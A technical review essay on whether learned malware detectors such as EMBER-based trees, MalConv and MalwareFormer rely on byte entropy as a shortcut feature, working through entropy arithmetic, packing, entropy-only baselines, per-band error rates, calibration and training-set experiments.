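# Testing whether malware detectors rely on shortcut features such as byte entropy

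## Learned malware detectors, byte entropy and shortcut features

A malware detector is a program that classifies a file as malicious or benign, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. For a long time, detectors relied mainly on signatures, which are patterns that analysts wrote by hand for each known malware family. To build a learned detector, engineers instead collect many labeled files, and a training algorithm adjusts a model until its scores agree with the labels. The model can reduce its training error by using any property that differs between the malicious and benign files, whether or not that property is what makes a program malicious. Some of these properties have more to do with how the engineers gathered the files than with what the files do.

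Byte entropy measures how evenly a stretch of data uses the 256 possible byte values. It is high in compressed and encrypted data, and malware authors often compress or encrypt their code, so a detector could do quite well in testing by flagging high-entropy files. Researchers call this kind of cue a shortcut feature, meaning one that predicts the label in the training data but stops helping when conditions change, because it isn't part of what makes a program malicious. It is not easy to establish whether a particular detector depends on a shortcut feature.

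### Windows programs and static detectors

Most of the research concerns Windows programs, which use the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file starts with headers that give the type of machine, the size of the code and the address where execution begins. A section table then lists the name, position and size of each section. The sections follow, typically .text for code, .data or .rdata for data and .rsrc for resources such as icons. An import table lists the functions the program uses from Windows libraries. Some files also have extra bytes, called the overlay, after the last section. Anderson and Roth (2018) note in *EMBER* that Windows accepts any section name, though nearly all compilers use the same few.

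A static detector classifies a program from its file, without running it. Dynamic analysis instead runs the program in a virtual machine and records its behaviour. This takes far more computation, and some malware checks for a virtual machine and behaves differently inside one. No static method can classify every possible program correctly, because the general problem is undecidable, but a static detector can stop a file before it runs.

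One of the two main kinds of static detector works on extracted features, and EMBER is the public standard for this kind. Anderson and Roth, then at the security company Endgame, published EMBER with features from 1.1 million PE files. Of these files, 900,000 are for training, divided equally between malicious, benign and unlabelled, and 200,000 are for testing. The EMBER software parses each file and records eight groups of features, including header fields, imported functions, section properties, a count of each byte value and statistics about printable strings. Function names have no natural numeric form, so a hash function assigns each name to one of a fixed number of slots. Each file is then represented by a list of 2,351 numbers. A later version added the header's data directories, which increased the length to 2,381, the figure given in *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE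 Files* (2022).

Anderson and Roth trained gradient-boosted decision trees on these vectors. The model builds 100 small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones, and sums their outputs to give a score. At a threshold where fewer than 0.1% of benign files were wrongly flagged, it caught about 93% of the malware. This figure is partly due to the labelling. A file counted as benign only if no antivirus vendor flagged it and as malicious only if more than 40 did, so doubtful files were left out, and Anderson and Roth call the dataset relatively easy. Elastic, which hosts the project's code, says that the 2018 release deliberately contains harder files. Elastic archived the code in April 2026, and a newer benchmark, *EMBER2024* (2025), continues the series, but the old data remain in use, for example in *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques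 for Malware Detection* (2026).

The other kind of static detector takes the raw bytes as input, without extracting features first. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known one, MalConv, which handles files of up to about two million bytes. An embedding layer replaces each byte with a short learned vector, because a byte's meaning depends on context and numerically close values need not be similar. Then 128 filters, each 500 bytes wide, pass over the file in steps of 500. The network keeps only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the file (global max-pooling), and a final layer turns those responses into a score. Pooling discards the position of each match, which helps because a PE file's contents can appear in almost any order. Anderson and Roth trained a MalConv on the files behind EMBER and found it slightly weaker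 than their trees, with 92.2% detection at the same false-alarm limit.

Raw-byte models have since grown larger. MalwareFormer, which Eljamal and Hendawi (2026) present in *Bytes to Threats*, is a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. It starts from a network pretrained on the bytes of images, shortens the byte sequence with a convolution and passes it through twelve attention layers. Given the first 50,000 bytes of each file, it reached 98.35% accuracy, compared with 95.71% for MalConv on the same input. In *Beyond Raw Bytes*, Kurlandski, Berger and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict missing or next pieces of program code before training them to classify malware. The code took the form of machine-code bytes, disassembled instructions or decompiled source. Before training, they removed every file that looked compressed or encrypted, arguing that such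 data resemble random noise, from which a language model can learn nothing.

### Packing

Most of the files that Kurlandski and colleagues discarded had been packed. A packer compresses or encrypts a program's code and data, then writes a new PE file containing the result and a short unpacking routine. When someone runs the new file, the routine restores the original instructions in memory and runs them, so the program behaves as before. A static detector, however, receives the unpacking routine, which is often obfuscated, and long stretches of packed data, as Li, Ming and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection*. It cannot read the original strings, imports and instructions. UPX, a widely used free packer, leaves a recognisable layout, with an empty section called UPX0 that reserves memory and a section called UPX1 that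 holds the packed data.

Malware authors pack programs to hide code from scanners. Legitimate developers also pack programs, to make downloads smaller or commercial software harder to copy or reverse-engineer. Dark Reading's *Unpacking Packed Malware* calls this regular practice and concludes that packing alone cannot separate malicious programs from benign ones. It also distinguishes packers that compress from packers that encrypt. Compressed data can keep some of the original's statistical regularities, while good encryption removes them, so encrypted programs tend to have somewhat higher entropy.

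### Byte entropy, worked through

The measure is Shannon entropy, after Claude Shannon, who introduced it in 1948. Take a window of N bytes, count how often each byte value i occurs, call the count nᵢ, and let pᵢ = nᵢ/N. Then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where the sum runs over the 256 byte values and values that do not occur add nothing. The unit is the bit.

A 256-byte window that holds only zeros has an entropy of 0 bits, because the one value present has p = 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. If each of the 256 possible values occurs exactly once, every p is 1/256, every term contributes 8/256, and the entropy is 8 bits, the maximum. That window could list the values from 0 to 255 in order, which is very predictable. Entropy depends only on how often values occur, not on their order, so high entropy does not prove that data are random.

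Genuinely random bytes come out lower. With 256 draws from 256 values, some values turn up several times and others not at all. For a window of this length the formula rearranges to

H = 8 − (1/256) Σ nᵢ log₂ nᵢ

so that a value occurring once costs nothing and every repeat pulls the total down. In a typical random window about 94 values are missing, 94 occur once, 47 twice, 16 three times and some five more often than that. Their repeats cost about 0.825 bits between them, which leaves 7.175. Wu, Noonan and Agaian (2011), in *Shannon Entropy based Randomness Measurement and Test for Image Encryption*, derived the exact expectation for several window lengths. Their concern was encrypted pictures, but a grey pixel also takes one of 256 values, so the arithmetic carries over to files unchanged.

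| Window length (bytes) | Highest possible entropy | Average for random bytes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 3.94 | 0.083 |
| 64 | 6 | 5.77 | 0.077 |
| 256 | 8 | 7.17 | 0.052 |
| 1,024 | 8 | 7.81 | 0.017 |

An entropy threshold therefore means little without a window length. Tools that look for packed files commonly use a cut-off of 7.0, according to Li and colleagues, though one popular scanner, Detect It Easy, has gone down to 6.5 and others use 7.4 to avoid false alarms. Apply 7.0 to 256-byte windows and nearly all random data pass, with the threshold about three standard deviations below their average. Apply 7.4 to the same windows and perfectly encrypted data will almost never qualify. In a 64-byte window nothing can reach even 6.5. (All of these are thresholds for "packed", and a tool that uses one has not yet said anything about "malicious".)

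Measuring entropy over a long window, such as a whole large file, removes the small-sample shortfall but combines code, text, padding and packed data into one number. For example, a file that is half zero bytes and half random bytes has a whole-file entropy of about 4.98 bits per byte, which is unremarkable even though half the file is as random as data can be.

Papers still quote old entropy figures for different kinds of content. *Wavelet decomposition of software entropy reveals symptoms of malicious code* (Wojnowicz, Chisholm and colleagues, 2016) repeats averages of 4.34 bits for plain text, 5.09 for native (ordinary, unpacked) executables, 6.80 for packed ones and 7.17 for encrypted ones. These figures date from 2007, and the native executables were 100 system files from Windows XP. The figures are averages over 256-byte blocks. Random bytes in a block of that size have an expected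 entropy of 7.17, which is why the encrypted average is not closer to 8.

More recent entropy figures differ from older ones, partly because researchers measure entropy differently. In the collection that Eljamal and Hendawi used, the distribution of whole-file entropy for benign files peaks at roughly 5.8 to 6.3 bits. This doesn't show that benign software has become more random since the older figure of 5.09, which was averaged over blocks, because a file's overall entropy is never lower than the average over its equal-sized blocks and is usually higher. The malware in the same collection spreads over a wider range, with sharp spikes at the high end that Eljamal and Hendawi attribute to particular families or packers.

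### How entropy gets into a detector

The simplest way to give a detector entropy is as a number. EMBER records the entropy of each section. In Anderson and Roth's sample record, for example, a .text section of 3,584 bytes has an entropy of 6.37. To build the feature vector, the software hashes each section's name to one of 50 slots and puts the section's entropy there. The entropy of .text always goes in the same slot, and that of UPX1 will usually go in a different one. A tree that splits on such a slot may therefore be using the entropy, the mere presence of a section with that name, or both.

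EMBER also contains a byte-entropy histogram, which comes from Saxe and Berlin's *Deep Neural Network Based Malware Detection Using Two Dimensional Binary Program Features* (2015). Their procedure slides a 1,024-byte window along the file in steps of 256 bytes. At each step it computes the window's entropy and pairs that value with each of the 1,024 bytes inside. It then counts the pairs in a 16-by-16 grid, with entropy ranges half a bit wide on one axis and ranges of byte values on the other, which gives 256 numbers. EMBER keeps the grid but uses a 2,048-byte window with steps of 1,024 bytes, and it divides the counts by their total to remove the effect of file size.

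A window of zeros adds its whole count to one corner cell of the grid, the one for the lowest entropy and lowest byte values. A 1,024-byte window of random data has an entropy near 7.81, so all of its bytes go into the top entropy row, with about 64 in each of the sixteen cells. Ordinary machine code falls in between and fills its row unevenly, since some byte values are much more common in instructions than others. Saxe and Berlin combined entropy with byte values because the same byte value means different things in different contexts, and the grid separates a value among processor instructions from the same value inside compressed data. The histogram therefore holds more than the share of the file at each entropy level, which is given by the row totals, because its column totals also give a coarse count of byte values that is independent of entropy.

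Deleting these features would not remove entropy from EMBER, because the vector also holds the plain byte histogram, the share of the file that each of the 256 byte values takes up. Those shares are the pᵢ in the formula, so whole-file entropy can be computed from them exactly. This makes the byte histogram a proxy feature, one that carries the same information as another feature and can stand in for it.

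Raw-byte models do not receive entropy as a feature, but they can still respond to it because it is a function of the bytes. One plausible way is through the zero byte. Compiled programs contain many zeros, in padding and in the upper bytes of small numbers, whereas random data contain on average one zero in 256 bytes. A filter that responds to long stretches with hardly any zeros would therefore track high entropy fairly closely. MalwareFormer's errors give some reason to take this possibility seriously, because they follow file entropy even though the model has no entropy feature. Eljamal and Hendawi found that it wrongly flagged 14.24% of benign files with an entropy between 7 and 8 bits, against 1.94% of benign files overall.

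### What counts as a shortcut

A well-documented shortcut in malware detection, known before concerns about entropy, comes from how researchers collect benign files. They tend to copy them from a fresh Windows installation, where most files come from Microsoft. Raff and colleagues report that models trained on such data learned to recognise "from Microsoft" instead of "benign" and did not generalise to files from another source, while models trained on an antivirus company's broader collection did generalise to the Windows installation data. According to Raff and Nicholas (2020), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification*, some models checked for the string "Microsoft Windows". Anderson and Roth may have seen the same problem when they ran an older Adobe detector, whose benign training files were mainly Windows programs, on the EMBER test set.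 It flagged 53% of the benign files, though they noted that outdated training data could also be the cause.

A definition that fits the Microsoft case comes from Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*. Let y be the label, and divide the detector's input into two parts, z_core and z_spurious. The names are justified if two conditions hold:

- under the training distribution, z_spurious and y are dependent given z_core;
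- under the deployment distribution, z_spurious and y are independent given z_core.

During training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but in deployment it carries none. Shortcut learning means that the model relies on the spurious part. The Microsoft string roughly meets both conditions, because it marks benign files in a collection taken from a Windows installation but is almost no help in identifying the many benign programs that other companies write.

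Tanaka and colleagues, who work on choosing optimisation algorithms, can stretch the numbers in a test problem in a way that provably makes no difference to certain algorithms. If a model then predicts those algorithms' performance less accurately, the loss must come from a shortcut. One model explained 85% of the variation on the original problems and 23% on the stretched ones. Malware researchers lack an exact equivalent. The nearest would be packing, which raises a program's entropy without changing its behaviour. But packing also replaces the imports, the section layout and nearly all the visible code, and a change in a detector's score could come from any of these.

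Shortcut features have no generally accepted definition. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three from the literature: a feature that works on familiar data but fails when the data shift, a feature whose link with the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes can break. The paper proposes its own definition, which compares two features using pairs of examples. For malware, these could be pairs of files that behave alike but differ in entropy, and pairs that have the same entropy but differ in behaviour. Each pair scores 1 if the detector gives both files the same verdict and 0 if not, minus 1 if the two true labels agree. A detector that relied only on entropy would average −1 on the pairs that behave alike and +1 on the pairs with equal entropy. One that relied only on behaviour would average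 0 on both. The shortcut bias is half the difference between the two averages, which is 1 for the entropy detector and 0 for the behaviour detector. This definition treats shortcut use as a matter of degree and makes clear which files to collect, but pairs that really match in behaviour can be hard to find.

### Why entropy is a hard case

Entropy fits the definition less neatly than the Microsoft string does, because it may remain informative in deployment. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of malware and 20% of benign programs have high entropy. High entropy is then three times as common among malware, so it is evidence that a file is malicious. In a training set with equal numbers of both classes, a high-entropy file has a 75% probability of being malicious. On an office network where one new file in a hundred is malicious, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 2.9%. Entropy is still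 informative there, since 2.9% is nearly three times the starting rate of 1%, but if every high-entropy file were blocked, about 97% of the blocked files would be benign.

Part of this problem is base rates, which affect every feature. Saxe and Berlin handle it by converting their network's score into a probability that accounts for how much malware a customer is likely to have. The conversion doesn't correct the other assumption, the factor of three. If 60% of the benign software on the new network also has high entropy, the factor drops to one and entropy becomes spurious in the strict sense. If the factor is between one and three, entropy is still evidence of malware, but weaker evidence than the detector's training implied. The difference between the factor in training and the real one depends on how often the malware and the benign software are packed, which depends on who collected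 the files and from where.

There is a further complication, and I think it does the most to muddle discussions of the subject.

The definition assumes that the core feature is present in the input. In a packed file it is mostly absent, because the instructions that would show what the program does are compressed or encrypted. Entropy is highest in the files where a static detector has the least other evidence. Relying on entropy in these files could be a flaw in training or a sensible use of the only evidence left, and a good test score is consistent with both.

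### Four claims to keep apart

"The detector uses entropy as a shortcut" can mean several things, and different experiments bear on each.

The weakest claim is that entropy predicts the label. This is a claim about a collection of files, so one can check it without a detector. Wojnowicz and colleagues took 39,968 files, half of them malicious, split each into 256-byte chunks and computed the entropy of every chunk. They then measured how strongly the entropy rises and falls along the file, at coarse and fine scales, and reduced the result to one score. That score alone classified 68.7% of the files correctly, where guessing would get 50.0%. The pattern of entropy therefore carries information about the label, but not nearly enough to account for detectors that score 98%. A detector trained on the same files might still not use that information.

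A second claim is that the detector's errors vary with entropy. MalwareFormer raised false alarms more often on high-entropy benign files, but it missed only 0.08% of malware in the top entropy range, compared with 1.42% overall. A detector that treated high entropy as a sign of malware would produce this pattern, but so would one that reacted to the unpacking routine or to a shortage of readable strings, because those tend to occur in the same files. Comparing groups of files cannot distinguish these explanations, however large the groups are.

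A detector relies on entropy if its output changes when entropy changes and everything else stays fixed. Testing this requires changing either the file or its feature vector. Overwriting the entropy values in a feature vector is easy, but they may then contradict the byte histogram, in which case the vector describes a file that could not exist. Changing the entropy of a raw file always changes its bytes, so experimenters have to specify which properties they hold fixed, such as the length, the headers, the position of the change and perhaps the code, and any finding of reliance is relative to those choices.

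The final claim is that relying on entropy does harm in deployment, by causing false alarms on packed benign programs or missing malware with unremarkable entropy, including malware packed in ways that keep entropy low. The harm depends on both the detector and the files it scans. At MalwareFormer's rate, a thousand benign programs in the top entropy range would produce about 142 false alarms. Staff might not notice the problem on an office network where hardly any legitimate software arrives packed, but a games company that packs its own releases would notice it on the first day.

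## Entropy-only baselines and error rates by entropy level

The two tests that take the least work leave the detector unchanged. One trains a second, much smaller classifier on entropy, usually with file size added, and measures how well it detects malware from those features alone. The other sorts the detector's test files by entropy and compares its error rates across entropy levels. Neither test changes any file's entropy, so neither can establish that the detector relies on it. They are still worth running first because they can show that a shortcut is too weak to explain a detector's accuracy, or that a collection of files is too easy to classify for any test on it to be informative.

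### How far entropy alone goes

A baseline is trained on each file's label and a few numbers about the file, such as its entropy and size. Its accuracy on held-out files is roughly what a detector could reach on the collection using only those numbers.

The accuracy of an entropy-only baseline depends on how it summarizes a file's entropy. Wojnowicz and colleagues tested several summaries on 7,991 held-out files, where guessing would be 50% accurate. The mean entropy of a file's chunks was 66.2% accurate. Adding the standard deviation raised accuracy to 70.4%. Adding their wavelet score instead, which reflects how entropy rises and falls along the file, raised it to 73.3%. A baseline using only the mean would therefore have understated how accurately a detector could classify files from entropy.

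A simple entropy threshold does about as well as the mean. *Binary-30K* (Bommarito, 2025) describes a collection of 29,793 files for Windows, Linux, macOS and Android, in which 36.9% of the malware and 1.4% of the benign files have an entropy of 7 bits or more. A rule that flagged those files would have a balanced accuracy of 67.8%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of malware caught and the share of benign files passed, so guessing gives 50% whatever the mix of files. Even this modest accuracy partly reflects how Bommarito assembled the collection, since the benign files come from operating-system releases and drivers, and all 164 Android files, which are compressed packages, are malicious.

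Baselines can also include other easily computed properties, which may show that entropy is not the main problem. In *MARS*, Choi (2026) had six large language models classify 597 Windows programs from extracted evidence such as imports and strings. For comparison, Choi trained a small classifier on five properties: processor architecture, file size, byte entropy, whether the file was packed and whether it was signed. The small classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 93.6%, while the language models averaged 92.4% when asked directly for a verdict. But architecture alone reached 86.9%, because 88.3% of the 32-bit programs were malicious, compared with only 14.3% of the 64-bit ones. The other four properties together added 6.7 points, and entropy's share of that could be small.

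Choi then built a harder test set from the 300 files, half for Windows and half for Linux, on which the small baseline classifier was least certain. The classifier's accuracy was 71.0% on these files, against 91.2% on the whole collection. The language models still scored between 84.0% and 94.0%, so they must have used something besides what the classifier had learned from those five properties. Choi does not call this an understanding of behaviour, because other superficial cues may remain.

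### A student thesis that combines several checks

*Malware Through the Lens of Computer Vision* (Cardeira, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, goes further by using baselines alongside other diagnostics. Its networks sort files into 14 classes instead of only separating malware from benign files. Twelve of the classes are kinds of malware, such as ransomware, worms or the Mirai botnet, and two are benign. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time, and the accuracies don't directly measure false alarms.

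The data were 10,010 unpacked files, plus between 520 and 997 files for each of six treatments. UPX and MPRESS are packers that produce runnable programs. The zlib and ZIP treatments compress the file, but the result isn't a runnable program. XOR is a simple form of encryption, and Mangle replaces telltale strings but changes little else. Cardeira turned every file into four kinds of image and trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, separately for each kind of image and each treatment. Each pixel in the entropy image gives the entropy of a 256-byte window that advances 16 bytes at a time. In the greyscale image, each pixel is a byte.

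The baselines were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. One received only the file size, another received the whole-file entropy and the mean and standard deviation of entropy over 4,000 windows, and a third received all of these features. Cardeira also looked for near-duplicates with TLSH, a hash that gives similar files similar values. Cross-validation divides the files into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the others, so when near-duplicates fall in different parts, the model trains on one and is tested on the other.

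| Treatment | Forest: size | Forest: entropy | Forest: both | Network: entropy image | Network: greyscale image | Files with a near-duplicate in another part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 98.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Mangle | 100.0% | 93.8% | 98.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| XOR | 99.9% | 82.9% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 54.5% |
| UPX | 98.3% | 89.2% | 96.8% | 99.9% | 87.2% | 56.9% |
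| zlib | 95.0% | 70.0% | 92.4% | 99.9% | 49.6% | 0.0% |
| ZIP | 94.0% | 66.9% | 93.8% | 99.8% | 54.3% | 0.0% |
| MPRESS | 52.5% | 72.9% | 86.5% | 99.6% | 96.5% | 0.0% |

The perfect scores on unpacked files mean little, because file size alone identifies the class and every file has a near copy elsewhere in the data. Size is a stronger cue than entropy in every condition except MPRESS, and adding entropy to size made the forest slightly worse in the other six.

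In the zlib row, size alone gives 95.0% but the greyscale network reached only 49.6%, so a high baseline does not show that a network uses the cue. The network either could not recover size from the resized image or did not learn to.

MPRESS is the most interesting case because it compresses most of the classes into a narrow range of file sizes and leaves no near-duplicates. Both kinds of network still beat the best forest by at least ten points, and Cardeira takes this as evidence that they learn something real about the classes. Under MPRESS the botnet files are 95 to 96 kilobytes long and all the others are 25 to 29, and every network identified the botnet files perfectly. The Markov image, one of the four image types, is a 256-by-256 grid that records how often each byte value follows each other value, so a longer file fills more cells. If the compressed bytes were random, a 27-kilobyte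 file would fill about a third of the grid and a 95-kilobyte file about three quarters, a difference that is easy to see. This weakens one of Cardeira's supporting arguments, that the network trained on Markov images cannot have used file size because the image's dimensions do not depend on it.

Cardeira also blacked out bands of rows at the top or bottom of the images to test whether the networks depended on headers or padding. With ZIP files, blacking out one row at the top cut the entropy-image network's accuracy from 100% to 52%, and blacking out four reduced it to chance. Blacking out rows at the bottom had a similar but more gradual effect. Taken at face value, these results contradict each other, because they imply that the network depended almost entirely on the top and almost entirely on the bottom. Cardeira's explanation is that images of compressed files are bright nearly everywhere,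 so the network failed because a black band looked like nothing in its training data. To check this, Cardeira cropped the bottom ten rows from the images, stretched them back to full size and retrained the network. Accuracy was 99.8% on ZIP and 99.6% on zlib, so the network does not need the padding, and Cardeira rejected the blackout results as an explanation of its decisions. However, the grain of the pattern may still reveal a file's size, because every image is stretched to 224 by 224 pixels whatever the file's length.

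Cardeira concludes that no single diagnostic is enough. The forests revealed the size cue but missed the near-duplicates, the duplicate search could not explain the MPRESS results, and the blackout test gave misleading results, as retraining later showed. I find this conclusion more convincing than the thesis's claim that the entropy images capture genuine family structure. The files are synthetic and of undisclosed origin, and Cardeira acknowledges that this may exaggerate the shortcuts. The XOR files also kept most of their original structure, and Cardeira draws no conclusions from them.

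### MalwareFormer's errors, band by band

The best available breakdown of a real detector's errors by entropy is for MalwareFormer. Eljamal and Hendawi trained and tested it on a public collection of 201,549 Windows programs from sources such as VirusShare and MalShare, after checking the labels against VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus engines on a file. The test set had 30,233 files, 17,211 malicious and 13,022 benign. MalwareFormer raised 253 false alarms and missed 245 malicious files. Eljamal and Hendawi then computed the entropy of the first 50,000 bytes of each test file, the part the model had received, and divided the files into six entropy bands.

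| Entropy (bits) | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy | Files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.00% | 1.82% | 98.84% | 86 |
| 2–4 | 0.97% | 2.54% | 98.59% | 1,279 |
| 4–5 | 1.17% | 1.54% | 98.64% | 3,165 |
| 5–6 | 1.34% | 3.30% | 97.96% | 6,044 |
| 6–7 | 2.07% | 1.62% | 98.18% | 14,648 |
| 7–8 | 14.24% | 0.08% | 99.06% | 5,011 |

The top band has by far the worst false positive rate and also the best accuracy. Both can be true only if the band contains very few benign files, and the table gives enough information to work out how few. Let b be the benign share of the band. The two kinds of error must add up to the total error of 0.94%:

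0.1424 b + 0.0008 (1 − b) = 0.0094

This gives b ≈ 0.061, or about 6%. The only whole-number counts that match all three published percentages after rounding are 302 benign files with 43 false alarms and 4,709 malicious files with 4 misses.

The 14.24% error rate is based on 43 misclassified files. Wilson's method, which suits small proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval of 10.7% to 18.6%. The interval is wide, but the rate for the rest of the test set, calculated by subtraction, is far outside it.

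| | 7–8 bits | All lower bands |
|---|---|---|
| Benign files | 302 | 12,720 |
| Malicious files | 4,709 | 12,502 |
| False alarms | 43 | 210 |
| Missed malware | 4 | 241 |
| False positive rate | 14.24% | 1.65% |
| False negative rate | 0.08% | 1.93% |
| Share of flagged files that are malware | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| Share of passed files that are benign | 98.5% | 98.1% |

The counts also give an entropy-only baseline for this collection: a rule that flagged every file in the top band, which starts at 7 bits, would catch 27.4% of the malware and wrongly flag 2.3% of the benign files, for a balanced accuracy of 62.5%. MalwareFormer's balanced accuracy is 98.32%, so a 7-bit cut-off explains only a small part of its success, however the model uses high entropy.

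### What a well-calibrated detector would do

A detector is well calibrated if its scores are accurate probabilities, so that nine in ten of the files it scores at 0.9 are malicious. Under Bayes' rule, such a detector should start from the odds of malware in a file's entropy band, then adjust for the file's other features. Those odds are 4,709 to 302, or about 15.6 to 1, in the top band and almost even in the lower bands combined.

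Suppose a benign file's other features are five times as common among benign files as among malware. In the lower bands, these features reduce the odds of malware to about 0.2 to 1, a probability of 16%, and the detector passes the file. In the top band, they reduce the odds only to 3.1 to 1, a probability of 76%, and the detector flags it. A benign file in the top band therefore needs much stronger evidence in its favour to be passed, while a malicious file there needs hardly any evidence against it to be flagged. A detector that handles these odds correctly should produce many false alarms and few misses in that band.

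Researchers who study risk scores in criminal justice have found the same pattern across groups of defendants. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) gives the general result that a classifier that makes mistakes cannot have both equal error rates and equal predictive values (the last two rows of the table above) across groups with different base rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score applied to groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At every shared threshold, the group with the higher base rate gets more false positives and fewer misses.

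The same book sets out an identity that Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017, and it makes the comparison exact. Let p be the share of malware in a band, PPV the share of flagged files that are malware, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The first factor, the odds of malware, is about 16 times higher in the top band than below it, but the false positive rate is only 8.6 times higher. Below the top band, 98.3% of MalwareFormer's alarms were correct. If the same share had been correct in the top band, the identity would give a false positive rate of 26.7% there. The observed rate is little more than half of that.

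This bears on how Eljamal and Hendawi read their table. They write that the model "has learned to strongly associate extreme entropy with malware", and in their conclusion they call the association overgeneralised. If it were overgeneralised on these data, one would expect alarms in the top band to be wrong more often than alarms elsewhere. They are wrong slightly less often. (Precision at one threshold is only a rough check on calibration, and a proper check would compare scores with outcomes inside the band.)

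The table also cannot separate the effect of entropy from that of the unpacking routines and missing strings that tend to go with it. Eljamal and Hendawi repeated the analysis using whole-file entropy and again found a high false positive rate in the top band (11.63%), with a false negative rate of 0.67%. They take this to confirm that the model has learned a genuine bias. The repeat does make it unlikely that cutting files off at 50,000 bytes produced the pattern. But the mix of malware and benign files is probably just as lopsided when files are sorted by whole-file entropy, so the repeat cannot separate the explanations either.

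Some detectors are deliberately given entropy as an input. *HilEnT* (Kale, Wijayasiri and colleagues, 2026) converts each file to a three-channel image in which two channels compare the file's entropy with cut-offs for the benign and malware classes. One of its four test collections was also used for MalwareFormer. Such a detector may well rely on entropy, but its errors at each entropy level could look the same as those of a detector that ignores entropy and recognises packers.

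Eljamal and Hendawi's practical worry still holds. In their collection, malicious high-entropy programs outnumber benign ones by 15.6 to 1, and few workplaces have a ratio close to that. If one high-entropy program in ten were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, only 44% of the alarms on high-entropy programs would be correct, instead of 99.1%.

### Packed files with ordinary entropy

The top entropy band does not necessarily separate packed files from unpacked ones. In *Prevalence and Impact of Low-Entropy Packing Schemes in the Malware Ecosystem*, Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on 50,000 malicious Windows programs submitted to VirusTotal between 2013 and 2019. They chose only files with an entropy below 7 bits in every section, in the overlay and in the file as a whole, so the usual rule would classify them all as unpacked.

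They ran each program in a virtual machine for up to 40 minutes and recorded every write to memory. After excluding code from ordinary Windows libraries, they counted a program as packed if it wrote at least 800 bytes and later executed them as instructions. They dropped 3,705 programs that did too little to judge. Of the remaining 46,295 programs, 14,583 (31.5%) were packed in a way that kept entropy low. Another 5,386 contained high-entropy code in gaps outside the file's sections, which the filters did not check, and this code was too small to raise the entropy of the whole file.

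Packed code can have low entropy because entropy depends only on how often byte values occur. A scheme that swaps each value for another hides the code from a reader without changing the entropy. Machine code averages about 6.2 bits in the programs that Mantovani and colleagues measured, well below the threshold.

The 31.5% is the share of low-entropy malware that is packed, in a sample chosen for low entropy. It is not the share of packed malware that has low entropy, and it does not cover benign software. It does show that entropy and packing are separate variables, so a test of one is not automatically a test of the other.

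Moving the threshold does not fix the problem. Li and colleagues tried entropy rules on 14,553 packed programs from the same low-entropy collection, and a cut-off of 7.0 failed to detect them. Lowering it to 6.5 helped only a little and wrongly marked many ordinary programs as packed. A single table can also cause an error. The Windows program WordPad keeps a jump table (a list of addresses) among its instructions, and a window of bytes over that table looks packed.

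Signature tools, which look for patterns left by known packers, are no more reliable on such files. Mantovani and colleagues found that the signatures of two popular tools matched 1.7% to 2.6% of the packed programs and 9.6% to 13.1% of the unpacked ones, though they should match packed programs more often.

Nearly half of MalwareFormer's test files have an entropy between 6 and 7 bits, a range that can include both ordinary programs and packed malware, so sorting by entropy cannot separate the two. To test how a detector responds to packing, an experimenter needs files whose packing status is known, which in practice means running the files or packing them oneself.

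## Varying the packed and unpacked files in the training data

Retraining can help explain why a detector flags packed files, which sorting a finished detector's errors cannot do. An experimenter builds several training sets that differ in how many of the benign and malicious files are packed, trains a new detector on each and compares the detectors' errors. If the training sets differ in nothing else, any change in the errors comes from the packing. The test examines a method of building detectors rather than one finished detector, so it is little help with a commercial product whose training data are secret.

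### How the test works

Let a be the share of benign training files that are packed and b the share of malicious ones. If the training set has equal numbers of both classes, Bayes' rule gives

P(malicious | packed) = b / (a + b)

Suppose the training data has equal numbers of malicious and benign files, and all the malware is packed (b = 1). If no benign files are packed (a = 0), the probability that a packed file is malware is 100%, and a detector can reach a perfect training score by checking for packing. The probability falls to 67% if half the benign files are packed and to 50% if all of them are, when packing gives no information about the label. The experimenter varies a or b and keeps the number of files, the class balance, the features and the algorithm the same.

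Each new detector then classifies the same test files, and the experimenter counts errors separately for packed benign, unpacked benign, packed malicious and unpacked malicious files. A detector that treats packing as a sign of malware will raise false alarms on packed benign files and miss unpacked malicious ones. An ordinary test can hide both problems, because test files from the same source as the training files include few packed benign or unpacked malicious files.

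The result concerns packing as a whole, and entropy is only one of the properties that packing changes.

### Programs from the wild and programs packed in the lab

Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020) ran the most thorough version of this test in *When Malware is Packin' Heat*. They started with 85,984 Windows programs that had circulated in 2017, about a third from an antivirus company and the rest from EMBER. They kept a program only if every available source agreed on whether it was malicious: the company's own analysis, a majority of seven VirusTotal engines and, for the EMBER files, the EMBER label.

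To decide which programs were packed, the researchers ran each one in two analysis systems that look for code unpacked at run time and searched for the signatures of known packers. They counted a program as packed if any of these checks was positive. They discarded another 6,898 programs that only rough heuristics had marked as possibly packed.

The final "wild" dataset has 50,724 programs: 33,681 packed malicious, 12,647 packed benign and 4,396 unpacked benign. It has no unpacked malware. The procedure had labelled 5,752 malicious programs as unpacked, but the researchers inspected 20 of them by hand, found unpacking routines in 18, and discarded the whole group. This was reasonable, but it means the experiments cannot show whether a detector misses malware because the malware is unpacked.

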